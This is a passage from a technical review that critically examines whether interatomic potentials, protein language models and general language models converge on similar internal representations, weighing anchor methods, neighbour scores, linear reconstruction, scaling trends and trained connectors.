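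The scores for whole materials are also hard to interpret without knowing the similarity expected by chance. Li and Walsh write that their similarities lie between 0 and 1, and vectors without negative entries can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For example, two lists of 100 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. For an oxide of sodium, manganese, cobalt and nickel, most models scored between 0.79 and 0.87 against MACE-large. The true chance level depends on how the entries are distributed and could be well below 0.75. Shuffling the order of the anchors in one model would measure it.

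The vector lengths suggest that the concern is real for some models. For the same oxide, the OMat24-trained MACE gives a vector of length 5.44, which means a typical similarity of 0.54 to an anchor. MACE-medium's vector has length 1.05, for a typical similarity of about 0.11. The embeddings in the OMat24-trained MACE therefore probably share a large common component that contains little information about any particular atom. Subtracting the average embedding before taking cosines would remove this component. Difference vectors, such as those for titanium dioxide, also cancel it, and they showed the poorest agreement.

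### Combining vectors from two models

If potentials share a set of coordinates, their vectors should be interchangeable. Li and Walsh tested this on the reaction that makes barium titanate from two simpler oxides. They represented the reaction as the product's vector minus the vectors of the starting materials. They then built a hybrid reaction vector, using MACE-large's vectors for the starting materials and another model's vector for the product, and compared it with the reaction vector computed from MACE-large alone.

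| Product vector from | Similarity of the model's own reaction vector to MACE-large's | Similarity of the hybrid to MACE-large's |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-medium | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| MACE-small | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| SevenNet | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| MACE trained on OMat24 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Orb-v3, conservative | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Orb-v3, direct | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Li and Walsh see the 0.82 similarity for conservative Orb-v3 as a sign that models trained on different data can be combined. Most of that similarity may come from how the hybrids are built, because each one keeps the starting-material vectors from MACE-large, the model it is compared with. If the product vector were unrelated to MACE-large's, and all the vectors had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the two shared starting materials alone would give a similarity of 2/3. Conservative Orb-v3's own reaction vector, which uses no vectors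 from MACE-large, scores only 0.48.

SevenNet and the OMat24-trained MACE have the opposite problem. Their vectors are three to five times as long as those of the other MACE models, so the product far outweighs the borrowed half of the hybrid. Rescaling the vectors first would make the test fairer, but it would still test only geometry, because Li and Walsh did not use the hybrids to predict an energy or any other measurable quantity.

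*Out-of-training properties* includes a more practical test. It fits a linear map from one model's embeddings of whole crystals to the other's, trains a simple predictor on the second model's embeddings, and then gives that predictor the translated ones. From UMA to Orb-v3, the scores for all nine properties stayed within 0.05 of those from Orb's own embeddings. In the other direction, eight of the nine stayed within 0.06. Each model therefore contains the information the other's predictor needs, but this doesn't establish that they arrange crystals alike, because the map could stretch or discard directions and was fitted using thousands of crystals embedded by both models.

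### The conflict over Orb and MACE

The near-zero overlap between Orb-v3 and MACE contradicts the 59-model study only if the two studies measured the same thing. In their October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues note that the studies differ in whether they compare single atoms or averaged structures, and in their measure, number of neighbours, data and use of anchors. They propose computing both scores on the same samples, before and after the anchor projection, but have not run this comparison. Existing results make some of these differences more likely explanations than others.

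Averaging over the atoms in each structure can greatly change the result. Suppose two models agree perfectly on how elements differ but order atoms of the same element at random. If a collection contains 30,000 oxygen atoms, an oxygen's 25 nearest neighbours will all be other oxygens, and the two models will share fewer than one in a thousand of them. After averaging, structures with similar compositions lie close together in both models, so the models can align strongly on structures even though they share almost no atomic neighbours.

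The choice of measure probably matters less. When all close pairs have similar inner products, CKNNA roughly equals the share of neighbours that two models have in common. It can be much higher only if a few pairs with very large inner products dominate the sum. So on the same inputs with the same $k$, CKNNA would rarely be high where neighbour overlap is near zero.

Neighbourhood size could contribute more. If the ten neighbours were chosen from all 282,847 atoms, they would make up about 1 in 28,000, a much finer test than the one in the 59-model study.

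The anchors may also have lowered the neighbour scores. Shi and colleagues note that Li and Walsh do not state whether they computed these scores from the original embeddings or from the anchor descriptions. Li and Walsh do write that the scores dropped significantly from their values in the original spaces, which suggests the latter. If so, the projection meant to make the models comparable removed some of their fine agreement. Reducing 256 numbers to 100 overlapping similarities could easily do this, especially since the anchors were chosen to cover MACE-small's embeddings and not Orb's.

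The best evidence on this point comes from the comparison of Orb-v3 and UMA published in November 2026, which used the conservative Orb-v3, single atoms and no anchors. Among 4,000 atoms, the final layers of Orb and UMA shared 33 per cent of each atom's ten nearest neighbours, and 25 per cent after the element averages were subtracted, compared with 0.25 per cent expected by chance. UMA is equivariant, as MACE is, so comparing single atoms does not by itself reduce agreement between Orb and an equivariant model to zero. The neighbourhoods were coarse, at 1 in 400 atoms, and the comparison did not test MACE itself. Still, the result makes the anchors and the scale of the neighbourhoods better explanations for near-zero agreement than a fundamental difference between the two kinds of potential.

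The two studies also disagree about which version of Orb is closer to MACE, and averaging can't explain the disagreement. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the conservative version aligned better. In Li and Walsh's test on the sodium oxide, the direct version had a similarity of 0.79 with MACE-large and the conservative version only 0.54. A single material is weak evidence, but the direct version was also closer when the reaction vectors were compared.

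*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) also finds a gap between Orb and other potentials, using final-layer CKA on Materials Project crystals, a method that needs no anchors or neighbours. MACE and CHGNet, another potential trained on crystals, scored above 0.8 with each other, while the older Orb v2 scored below 0.4 with each of three other potentials. Orb v2 predicts forces directly, so its low scores fit the 59-model finding that direct versions of Orb are the outliers. MACE and CHGNet were both trained on MPtrj, which may partly explain their high score.

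Steier's main experiment also shows why agreement between averaged embeddings can be shallow, since two potentials can both encode composition but differ widely in how they encode the arrangement of atoms. For ten models of small molecules, he removed everything a linear fit could predict from composition and tested how well the remainder predicted the gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels. The remainder explained 53 per cent of the variation in the gap for the best model and 8 per cent for the worst, a version of MACE trained on energies. Retraining the same MACE design on the gap itself raised its figure to 44 per cent.

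### Rebuilding one model's embeddings from another's

Low neighbour overlap can result from harmless stretching. A linear map fitted between two models undoes any stretch, so whatever mismatch remains is a more serious difference. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, used this test on MACE, UMA and two further potentials, PET-MAD and DPA-3.1. They scaled each model's embeddings to a total variance of 1, fitted a linear map $P$ on more than 250,000 atoms, and measured the error on $n=1{,}000$ others:

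$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\mathbf{e}'_i-P\,\mathbf{e}_i\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}'_i$ are the two models' embeddings of the same atom. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average.

The average error was 0.66, so the map missed about 44 per cent of the variance (the square of the error). When Chorna and colleagues fitted a separate map around each test atom, which allows for curved relationships, the error fell to 0.37, or about 14 per cent of the variance. Embeddings taken just before the last layers, which produce the energy, were easier to rebuild, with errors of 0.54 for the single map and 0.30 for the separate maps. The last layers therefore add some of the differences between models.

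For comparison, four versions of MACE trained on different data had average errors of 0.31 and 0.12. Changing the training data within one design therefore mattered much less than changing the design, data and training method together. Errors also depended on which model's embeddings were being rebuilt from which. MACE's embeddings were the easiest to rebuild from those of other models, and DPA-3.1's were the hardest. PET-MAD's embeddings were the best for rebuilding the others, although it was trained on the smallest dataset, with fewer than 100,000 structures.

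Chorna and colleagues conclude that each potential encodes chemistry in its own way, which they find unsurprising. In principle, a model could store the energy in a single number and fill the rest of its embedding with unrelated information. This also explains how properties can still be predicted after translation between Orb and UMA, even though much of an embedding cannot be rebuilt. The predictions depend on the parts that the models share, while the reconstruction error also includes variation that may be unrelated to any property a chemist would want to predict.

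### Translation without matched atoms

All of these methods use matched atoms or structures. Anchors require the same atoms in every model, and linear maps require thousands of matched examples. A harder test would be to translate between two sets of embeddings without knowing which ones match. This could succeed only if the two sets had similar enough shapes to infer the matches.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed this test for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained networks to translate one text model's embeddings into another's through a shared intermediate space. They trained the networks to make the translations indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, to recover the original embedding when translating back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. The translated embeddings were close to those that the second model gives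 the same texts, even when the two models had different architectures and training data.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for potentials, or for any other models of matter. Li and Walsh did use optimal transport, a measure that ignores which atom is which and finds the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. It separated the models into three groups, which were the MPtrj-trained MACE models, the equivariant models trained on OMat24, and the two Orbs. But the coordinates it compared already depended on 100 matched anchors. Shi and colleagues point out that ordinary similarity scores don't settle the question either, because two models can agree on paired inputs even when neither space contains enough information to recover the pairing.

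A translation between interatomic potentials could also succeed for a trivial reason. Atoms of each element form distinct clusters, and some elements are far more common than others. A translator could match most elements by frequency alone, pairing the largest cluster in one model with the largest in the other, then the second largest, and so on. A convincing test would therefore use atoms of a single element, such as oxygen, and check whether the translator can match an oxygen atom in a given crystal to the same atom in the other model, among thousands of other oxygens.

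## Whether larger and more accurate models agree more

If models are converging, they must agree more as they improve. But a newer potential usually has more parameters, lower errors and more training data than an older one, so if it also agrees better with other potentials, any of the three could be the reason. Agreement that rises with accuracy would suggest that good solutions resemble each other, but if agreement depends on training data, models may resemble each other only because they learned from the same structures.

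### Potentials approach the most accurate one

Edamadaka and colleagues plotted each potential's energy error on OMat24 crystals against its CKNNA score with UMA Medium, the most accurate potential in that test. Potentials with lower errors tended to have representations more similar to UMA Medium's. They did not report a correlation for this trend.

The errors were not comparable at first, because the potentials learned from different DFT settings. Of the 34 potentials, 15 learned energies computed with OMat24's settings and 15 learned energies computed with those of the Materials Project, an older collection of crystals. Different settings shift the energy by an amount that depends largely on which atoms are present. The team therefore fitted a formula that predicts energy from the number of atoms of each element. They fitted it once to the DFT energies and once to each potential's own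 predictions, and compared only what was left over. If $E_i$ is the DFT energy of structure $i$, $\hat E_i$ is the potential's prediction, and $L_i$ and $\hat L_i$ are the values from the two fitted formulas, then

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|(E_i-L_i)-(\hat E_i-\hat L_i)\right| ,$$

with $N=1{,}000$ crystals.

Suppose one setting gives every titanium atom an energy 0.5 electronvolts lower than another setting does, and every oxygen atom an energy 0.2 lower. The energy of titanium dioxide is then 0.9 electronvolts lower per titanium atom in all its crystal forms, and the fitted formulas account for the difference. But if oxygen's shift depends on what it is bonded to, the formulas can't account for all of it, and even a potential that reproduced its training energies perfectly would have an error on this test.

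This gives an advantage to the 15 potentials that learned OMat24's settings. They also trained on OMat24 structures, as did UMA Medium, the reference model. Potentials with low error on this test therefore tend to share training data with the reference model, and this shared data could produce the trend even if accuracy had no effect of its own.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from comparing models within a family. EquiformerV2 has two series of models, one trained only on OMat24 and the other on OMat24 plus two other collections. Each series has models with 31, 87 and 154 million parameters. In both, the larger models were more accurate and closer to UMA Medium. Training data can't explain these trends because it is the same for every model in a series. But size and accuracy rise together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and each series has only three models.

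The trend also covers only networks that learned energies and forces. According to *Self-supervising science* (amorehead, 2026), a group at Imperial College London found that generative models of materials, which learn to produce new structures, tend to diverge from one another unless they also learn to predict physical properties.

### What closeness to one model leaves out

The plot shows only how closely each model resembles UMA Medium, whereas the hypothesis is that good models come to resemble one another. If two potentials each share 15 of a crystal's 25 nearest neighbours with UMA Medium, they must share at least 5 with each other. If each shares only 12 with UMA Medium, they may share none with each other. Potentials with moderate scores against a single reference can therefore still differ widely from one another.

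The reference model, UMA Medium, can also strengthen the trend artificially. It has the lowest error by definition and agrees perfectly with itself, so any trend line should leave it out. UMA Small shares UMA Medium's design and data, so a careful analysis would also test the trend without it.

Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping their 78 vision models by ability and comparing the models within each group. Edamadaka and colleagues have the scores to do the same, since they compared every pair of models on OMat24. Their information imbalance results cover all pairs, and the weaker models there often carry almost unrelated information, as convergence predicts. However, they also found that agreement on these crystals depended mostly on training data, so weak models may differ from one another partly because they learned from different datasets.

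### An accurate model that stands apart

The team repeated the test on 1,000 small molecules from QM9. A conservative Orb V3 trained on crystals had the lowest error, and potentials with lower errors were again closer to it. This time the team used distance correlation, because they doubted that near neighbours mean much for molecules so unlike the crystals in most potentials' training data. On this measure, two potentials that each score $s$ against the best one can score as low as $2s^2-1$ against each other, which is 0.62 for $s=0.9$ and 0.28 for $s=0.8$.

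The exception was MACE-OFF, which had a low error on QM9 but aligned weakly with Orb V3, UMA and the other accurate potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret it as stuck in a local optimum, a solution that works well for a narrow range of molecules, while Orb V3 lies near a global optimum that other models approach. This interpretation needs separate evidence, because if every accurate model that aligned weakly with the others counted as a local optimum, no model could count against convergence. The team supports it with results on GMTKN55, a broader set of tests of molecular energies, where Orb V3 does substantially better than MACE-OFF.

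Training data may also explain why MACE-OFF aligns weakly with the other potentials on QM9. MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules like those in QM9, while most of the others were trained only on crystals. Those potentials may agree on QM9 because they represent molecules in similar ways learned from crystals. UMA complicates this explanation, since it was also trained on molecules and still aligns weakly with MACE-OFF. Under either explanation, low error on a set of molecules was not enough to bring a potential's representation close to the others.

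The ranking by error is also less clear-cut on QM9 than on OMat24. QM9's energies come from the B3LYP functional, while most of the potentials were trained on PBE energies and MACE-OFF on energies from a third functional. Part of each potential's error may therefore come from the difference between its functional and B3LYP.

### Small and large members of one family

The QM9 result helps separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. The best potential on that dataset has about 26 million parameters, roughly 55 times fewer than UMA Medium. If size were driving the agreement, the other models' representations should have approached UMA's.

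Within a model family, size makes little difference to the representations. Edamadaka and colleagues report that small and large versions of one design have very similar representations, and they suggest using small models in place of large ones to save compute. The versions differ in size by a factor of about five for EquiformerV2 and almost ten for UMA. If a small model already represents crystals much as a large one does, extra parameters can increase agreement only a little. But the similarity may not extend to finer details. In Li and Walsh's comparison of two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, the small and medium versions of MACE distinguished the forms quite differently from the large one.

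The model sizes listed in the paper are not entirely reliable. It lists MACE-MP Medium with fewer parameters than MACE-MP Small and exactly as many as MACE-OFF Medium, which looks like a copying error.

The evidence from brain recordings is similar. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares 14 networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. The networks become more alike as they get better at decoding a set of standard markers from the signal, but it is still unclear whether they also become more alike as they get larger.

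### Larger protein models are not always better

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how alignment changes with the size of a protein model. Edamadaka and colleagues included ESM-2 with 8, 150 and 650 million parameters and ESM C with 300 and 600 million, but report no trend with size. The available studies test whether larger protein models are better, which matters here because Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to converge by getting closer to a best solution.

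The training loss of protein language models improves less with size than that of models of ordinary language. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained networks of 5 to 650 million parameters, each in a single pass through up to 20.8 billion amino acids. All levelled off at a loss of about 2.4, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 11 equally likely amino acids. Their 35-million-parameter network reached 11.43 on this scale, compared with a published 10.98 for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. The ESM-2 figure comes from another team, so the test proteins may differ.

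A shortage of varied data may be responsible. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* describes experiments with over 300 networks of up to 10.7 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the standard UniRef database during training, networks that predict the next amino acid showed diminishing returns, and networks that fill in hidden ones began to overfit, learning details of the training set that don't carry over to other proteins. The researchers added proteins from environmental samples to avoid both problems. The loss of *ProteomeLM*, which learns from all the proteins of an organism together, improved up to 112 million parameters but not at 328 million, and its developers also attribute this to limited data.

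Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, isolated the effect of data by comparing 14 networks trained the same way on yearly snapshots of the UniRef database from 2011 to 2024. They tested the networks on ProteinGym, a collection of experiments that measure how well mutated proteins work. Predictions improved overall but got worse between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained a billion sequences. For one well-studied protein, the bacterial enzyme β-lactamase, the correlation between prediction and experiment rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the gains from more data have not yet levelled off. Some of the ups and downs may be chance, because they trained only one network per year of data.

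Nobody seems to have tested whether training protein models on more sequences makes their representations more similar. More text does have this effect on language models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), models each trained on a single language became steadily more aligned, measured by last-layer CKA, as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

### Why large models misjudge mutations

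Predicting the effects of mutations is the clearest case in which larger protein models do worse. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six sizes of ESM-2 on 154 ProteinGym experiments. The version with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. In *protein lms*, arogozhnikov (2026) summarises an analysis by Pascal Notin in which the performance of several families of protein models levels off after a billion parameters and declines after five billion.

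The cause is how these models score a mutation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new amino acid's probability to the original's. Suppose a medium-sized model gives the original leucine a probability of 0.5 and valine 0.2. The mutation to valine scores −0.9, a mild effect. A larger model that gives leucine 0.99 and valine 0.002 scores the same mutation −6.2. If the larger model gives the original amino acid such a high probability at nearly every position, almost every mutation looks harmful, and the scores no longer show which positions tolerate change. Very small models have the opposite problem, because they spread probability across many amino acids at every position and score most mutations near zero.

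Hou and colleagues found both failures in predictions for PTEN, a much-studied human protein in which about 20 per cent of mutations are harmful. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, but the correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest and the largest versions. Across all the experiments, models did best when they gave the original amino acids a probability of about 0.3, and at that level their size made little difference.

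This failure concerns a model's output probabilities, but its embeddings could keep improving. The evidence on embeddings is mixed. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* reports the result in its title for predictors trained on embeddings. However, the review *The DNA dialect* cites a 100-billion-parameter model that did best both when researchers trained predictors on its embeddings and when they trained the model further. amorehead reports that ESMFold2 predicts protein structures better when a larger language model supplies its embeddings.

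A model's size affects the geometry of its embeddings. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* identifies a direction in ESM embeddings that runs from ordinary cellular proteins, through viral ones, to random sequences. Larger models compress this direction, but more for some virus families than for others. A small and a large ESM model may therefore agree well about some groups of proteins and poorly about others.

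A direct test would measure how closely each of the six sizes of ESM-2 aligns with a structure model such as ESM-IF1, using one protein per family. If alignment rises as training loss falls, it should keep rising up to 15 billion parameters. If it follows the ability to predict the effects of mutations, it should peak near 650 million. The test would also need several training runs per size, because chance differences between runs can be large. Hou and colleagues compared five versions of ESM-1v that differ only in random seed. For about 10 per cent of proteins, the versions' average loss per amino acid differed by more than 0.5.

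### Recent language models leave the 2024 trend

Language models span a much wider range of ability than potentials do, and they can already be used to test whether a published trend predicted later models, which isn't yet possible with potentials. Koepke and colleagues took the trend line from the data in Huh and colleagues' 2024 study, which relates a model's language ability to its alignment with vision models, and extended it to newer models. They evaluated 55 language models in all and counted a model as new if it beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark.

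On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the new models did not follow the line. Koepke and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average every time. It ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. At −1.75, the squared errors total 2.75 times those from guessing the average. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning made the fit worse, so the extra training doesn't explain the poor fit.

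The trend partly held on two measures closer to what language models learn in training. $R^2$ was 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text. However, recent models score near the top of such tests, which makes them hard to tell apart. The trend on these two measures also did not hold when the team used calibrated measures of overall geometry instead of shared neighbours.

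A negative $R^2$ means that the old line predicts badly, but alignment may still be rising. The vision model was also held fixed. Koepke and colleagues found the same levelling-off with four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet scaled up the vision and language models together. Results for other kinds of data vary. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment rose slightly with language ability for video but not for sound. Brbic Lab, the group behind the Aristotelian hypothesis, reports that neighbour overlap between video and language models still rises with scale after correction for width and depth.

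A later study, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, re-examined Koepke and colleagues' result and found that the captions affect it. The study compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captioned pictures.

| Pictures and captions | Measure of language ability | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short machine-written captions | MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.26, not significant |
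| Wikipedia, short and noisy captions | MMLU | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, detailed human-written captions | MMLU | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, captions cut to a tenth of their length | MMLU | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, full captions | ARC (science questions) | 0.73 |

Short summaries of DOCCI's captions did almost as well as the full captions, so the captions' success evidently doesn't come from their length. The paper attributes it to clean text that describes what is in the picture.

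These correlations conflict less with Koepke and colleagues' result than they seem to, because they pool old and new models. A large gap between the weakest and strongest models could produce them even if the newest had levelled off. The correlation also depends on which ability is tested. On DOCCI, alignment had no significant relationship with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Unlike knowledge of the world, which helps with both pictures and text, arithmetic has little to do with what a photograph shows.

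In the same study, the best match on the Wikipedia pictures was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B, and final layers never gave the best match. About 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models' embeddings captured most of the agreement. Protein models may show a similar pattern across layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that versions of ESM-2 with 650 million or more parameters already predict mutations well from their middle layers and gain little from later ones. Comparing last layers, as the 59-model study did, could therefore miss convergence in earlier layers.

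The caption result suggests that QM9 is a promising place to check whether larger string models agree more with coordinate models, because its strings describe the molecules almost completely. The 59-model study can't settle this, because MoLFormer, ChemBERTa and ChemGPT differ in design, training data and, for ChemGPT, notation, as well as in size (47 million to 1.2 billion parameters). A test would require training one string model at several sizes and comparing each with the same potential.

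## General language models compared with chemistry and protein models

Nobody trains general language models to reproduce DFT energies or protein structures. If a language model's representations still arrange molecules as an interatomic potential's do, shared training labels can't be the reason.

This argument holds only when researchers compare the models as they are. Many systems for chemistry and biology join a language model to a scientific model through a *connector*, a small network trained to convert one model's embeddings into a form that matches the other's. If the models agree after this training, they contain related information, but they may not have arranged any of it similarly beforehand.

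### SMILES strings and coordinates as prompts

Edamadaka and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS on QM9 molecules without a connector. They wrote two kinds of prompt with SMILES strings. One kind had long instructions telling the model to act as a scientific encoder and place similar structures close together. The other had only a one-sentence instruction, because the team worried that extra text would draw the model's attention away from the molecule. The prompts with coordinates used the same single sentence.

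When given molecules as SMILES strings, the language models aligned strongly with MoLFormer and the other string models. They also aligned with interatomic potentials about as well as the specialised string models did, even though the language models were trained mostly on ordinary text and the string models only on molecules.

Some of this agreement may be superficial. A language model and MoLFormer receive the same strings, and strings that share most of their characters tend to have similar embeddings in both models, whatever either has learned about chemistry. A simple control would use the count of each character in a string as that molecule's embedding, then measure how well these counts align with MoLFormer and with the potentials. The study includes a random baseline but not this control.

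The coordinate prompts produced embeddings that Edamadaka and colleagues describe as close to noise. When they let Qwen3 write a reply to one of these prompts, it treated the list of element symbols as a faulty SMILES string. It also counted nine carbons and nine hydrogens in a molecule that has seven carbons and ten hydrogens. The embeddings were computed before Qwen3 wrote the reply, so the reply is only indirect evidence of what they contain.

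This failure limits what the SMILES result can show. The coordinates determine the bonds that a SMILES string describes, so if the language models had a representation of molecules that didn't depend on notation, either prompt should have led to it. Their agreement with potentials depended on a notation that is common in chemical writing. However, the coordinate format may have made the task needlessly hard. The example prompt gives each coordinate to ten decimal places, so most of it is digits with no chemical importance. An easy check would be to repeat the test with coordinates rounded to two decimals.

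The paper's table lists DeepSeek R1 at 685 billion parameters, but the methods section describes a version "distilled onto Llama 8B", an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's outputs. The team ran the language models on four processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 320 in total. Even at half a byte per parameter, 685 billion parameters would need about 340 gigabytes. DeepSeek was therefore almost certainly the smallest of the three language models, since GPT OSS has 20 billion parameters and Qwen3 has 30 billion. Three unrelated models within a factor of four in size can't show whether larger language models agree more with potentials.

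### Protein names and the recall of text

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) made a similar comparison for proteins in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. Isola and Cheung also worked on the original platonic hypothesis paper. The team gave Qwen3-14B the names of 1,024 proteins from the UniProt database and asked it to summarise each one, including its family, structural domains and binding sites. For each protein, they averaged the last layer's lists of numbers over the first 128 tokens the model wrote. They then compared these averages with ESM-3's embeddings of the same proteins' structures, using the version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal.

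Averages across the beginning, middle and end of the generated text aligned better with ESM-3 than any one of those parts did. The paper shows the protein scores only as a plot, but it gives numbers for a parallel test on captioned pictures. The average over the generated text scored 0.41 against the vision model DINOv2, compared with 0.29 for the best single generated token and 0.18 for an average over the prompt. Averaging no longer helped when Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, so the gain isn't a side effect of averaging itself.

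If the caption result carries over to chemistry, the 59-model study may have underestimated how well language models can align with potentials, because it used embeddings taken before the models wrote any reply. Letting each model write about the molecule first would test this, but would also change what the comparison measures.

A protein's name doesn't include its amino acid sequence or its coordinates. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 about human sigma alcohol dehydrogenase, its reply began with other alcohol dehydrogenases and the fact that some occur in the liver. Anything in the embedding that relates to the protein's structure must come from the name or from text about proteins in the training data. Biologists wrote much of that text after studying the structures, and some of it may come from the same databases that supplied ESM-3's training data. Agreement with ESM-3 therefore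 shows that written knowledge about proteins reflects their structure and that Qwen3 has retained some of it, but not that a language model worked out anything about structure independently.

The names alone could also produce some agreement. Proteins that share a word such as "kinase" in their names often belong to the same family and have similar shapes, so a model that only grouped proteins by the words in their names would place many of them near proteins with similar shapes. Comparing proteins within one family would reduce this effect. The method also can't be used on a newly designed protein, which has no name in the literature and no text for the model to recall.

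The accuracy of the recalled text also seems to matter. Given a caption about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin, OLMo3, a weaker language model, wrote that the station was in Ontario. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMo3's texts through Qwen3, alignment with the vision model rose at first and then fell as they included more of each text. They suggest that the later parts conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. If so, language models should align less closely with protein models on obscure proteins, whose descriptions are more likely to contain mistakes.

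### What a trained connector adds

An older study found weaker agreement for obscure proteins, but it used connectors. In *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation*, Shu, Duan and colleagues (2024) paired three language models with four networks that take protein structures as input. They took 20,000 proteins from the Protein Data Bank and gave the language models a short description of each, which included its name, organism, chains and length but not its sequence.

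For every pair of models they trained two connectors, each a single layer that multiplies an embedding by a table of weights. The connectors give both models' embeddings the same length. If $g_i$ is the converted structure embedding of protein $i$ and $t_i$ is its converted text embedding, the alignment score is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(g_i,t_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\cos(g_i,t_j)\right| ,$$

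where $N$ is the number of proteins and $M$ the number of mismatched pairs. A perfect score of 1 requires matching embeddings to point the same way and all mismatched ones to be at right angles.

| Structure model | Untrained connectors | Gemma 2 2B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Llama 3.1 70B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | −0.02 to 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GearNet | −0.03 to −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
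| GVP | −0.03 to 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GAT | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The untrained scores would be close to zero even if both models arranged the proteins identically, so they don't support Shu and colleagues' inference that the models have no meaningful alignment without a learned map. An untrained connector multiplies each embedding by random numbers, which puts the two models' embeddings in unrelated coordinates. In the invented example of ethanol, propanol and benzene, the quarter turn puts each molecule's two embeddings at right angles, so a direct comparison would score zero, while CKA would be 1. Computing CKA or a neighbour score on the original protein embeddings would show whether the models arrange the proteins similarly without a connector.

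The trained scores are more informative. They come from proteins held out of the connectors' training, so the connectors learned something that carries over to other proteins. Training also doesn't guarantee agreement, since the scores for GAT stayed below zero. But the held-out proteins were a random tenth of the collection, so a connector that had learned where to place lysozymes during training could place another lysozyme correctly in the test. Shu and colleagues point out that many entries are versions of the same protein or close relatives, and use this to explain why mismatched pairs kept fairly high similarities after training.

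For the three structure models whose connectors worked, scores rose with the size of the language model. This may reflect convergence, but some of the rise could come from more flexible connectors, because the connectors grew too. The connector attached to the language model has as many rows and columns as the language model's embedding has entries, which makes about 5 million weights for Gemma ($2{,}304^2$) and 67 million for the largest Llama ($8{,}192^2$). Scores also rose when the team retrained GearNet to produce longer embeddings, and when they gave the structure model's connector a second layer.

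Shu and colleagues compared ten proteins that have many entries in the archive with ten that have few. The popular ones, such as human carbonic anhydrase, generally had better scores than the rare ones, such as an enzyme from the bacterium *Legionella*. This fits the recall explanation, since language models have probably learned from more text about popular proteins. But the connectors were also trained on more examples of those proteins. When the team made errors on rare proteins count for more during that training, the overall scores rose by between 0.005 and 0.05, so the connectors' training data seem to account for part of the problem. Twenty proteins are too few to separate the two causes, but a larger study could compare how often a protein appears in text with how often it appears in the archive.

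Training can also produce agreement inside a single network. In *Bi-semantic Chemical Embedder for Joint Representation Learning of SMILES and Natural Language*, Segura, Goumaz and colleagues (2026) inserted SMILES strings after the chemical names in 14.4 million documents and trained a network, CheMatE, to fill in hidden tokens. They then trained it to place each of about 20,000 SMILES strings close to a passage that mentions a similar molecule. They measured similarity with Morgan fingerprints, a standard method that lists the small fragments around each atom.

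The team compared CheMatE with 12 other methods on 31 tasks that use SMILES strings. It was among the best on 30 of them, while the version without the last stage of training was among the best on 18. If CheMatE arranges molecules much as a potential does, the fingerprints would be an obvious reason, because chemists designed them to capture similarity and the training rewarded the network for following them.

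Alignment that arises without being trained for is harder to distinguish from trained alignment in general language models than in potentials. Web pages often give a compound's name, its SMILES string and its properties together, so a language model trained on them has already had a much weaker, unplanned form of alignment training.

### One molecule in nine notations

A model that represented the molecule itself, and not just the string, should respond similarly when the notation changes. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 language models on the same molecules in nine notations, including three kinds of SMILES, SELFIES, systematic chemical names, and two formats, CML and MolJSON, that list every atom and bond explicitly. In two-dimensional plots, the models' embeddings formed separate clusters for different notations. Raja and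 colleagues concluded that the models do not build an internal encoding independent of notation.

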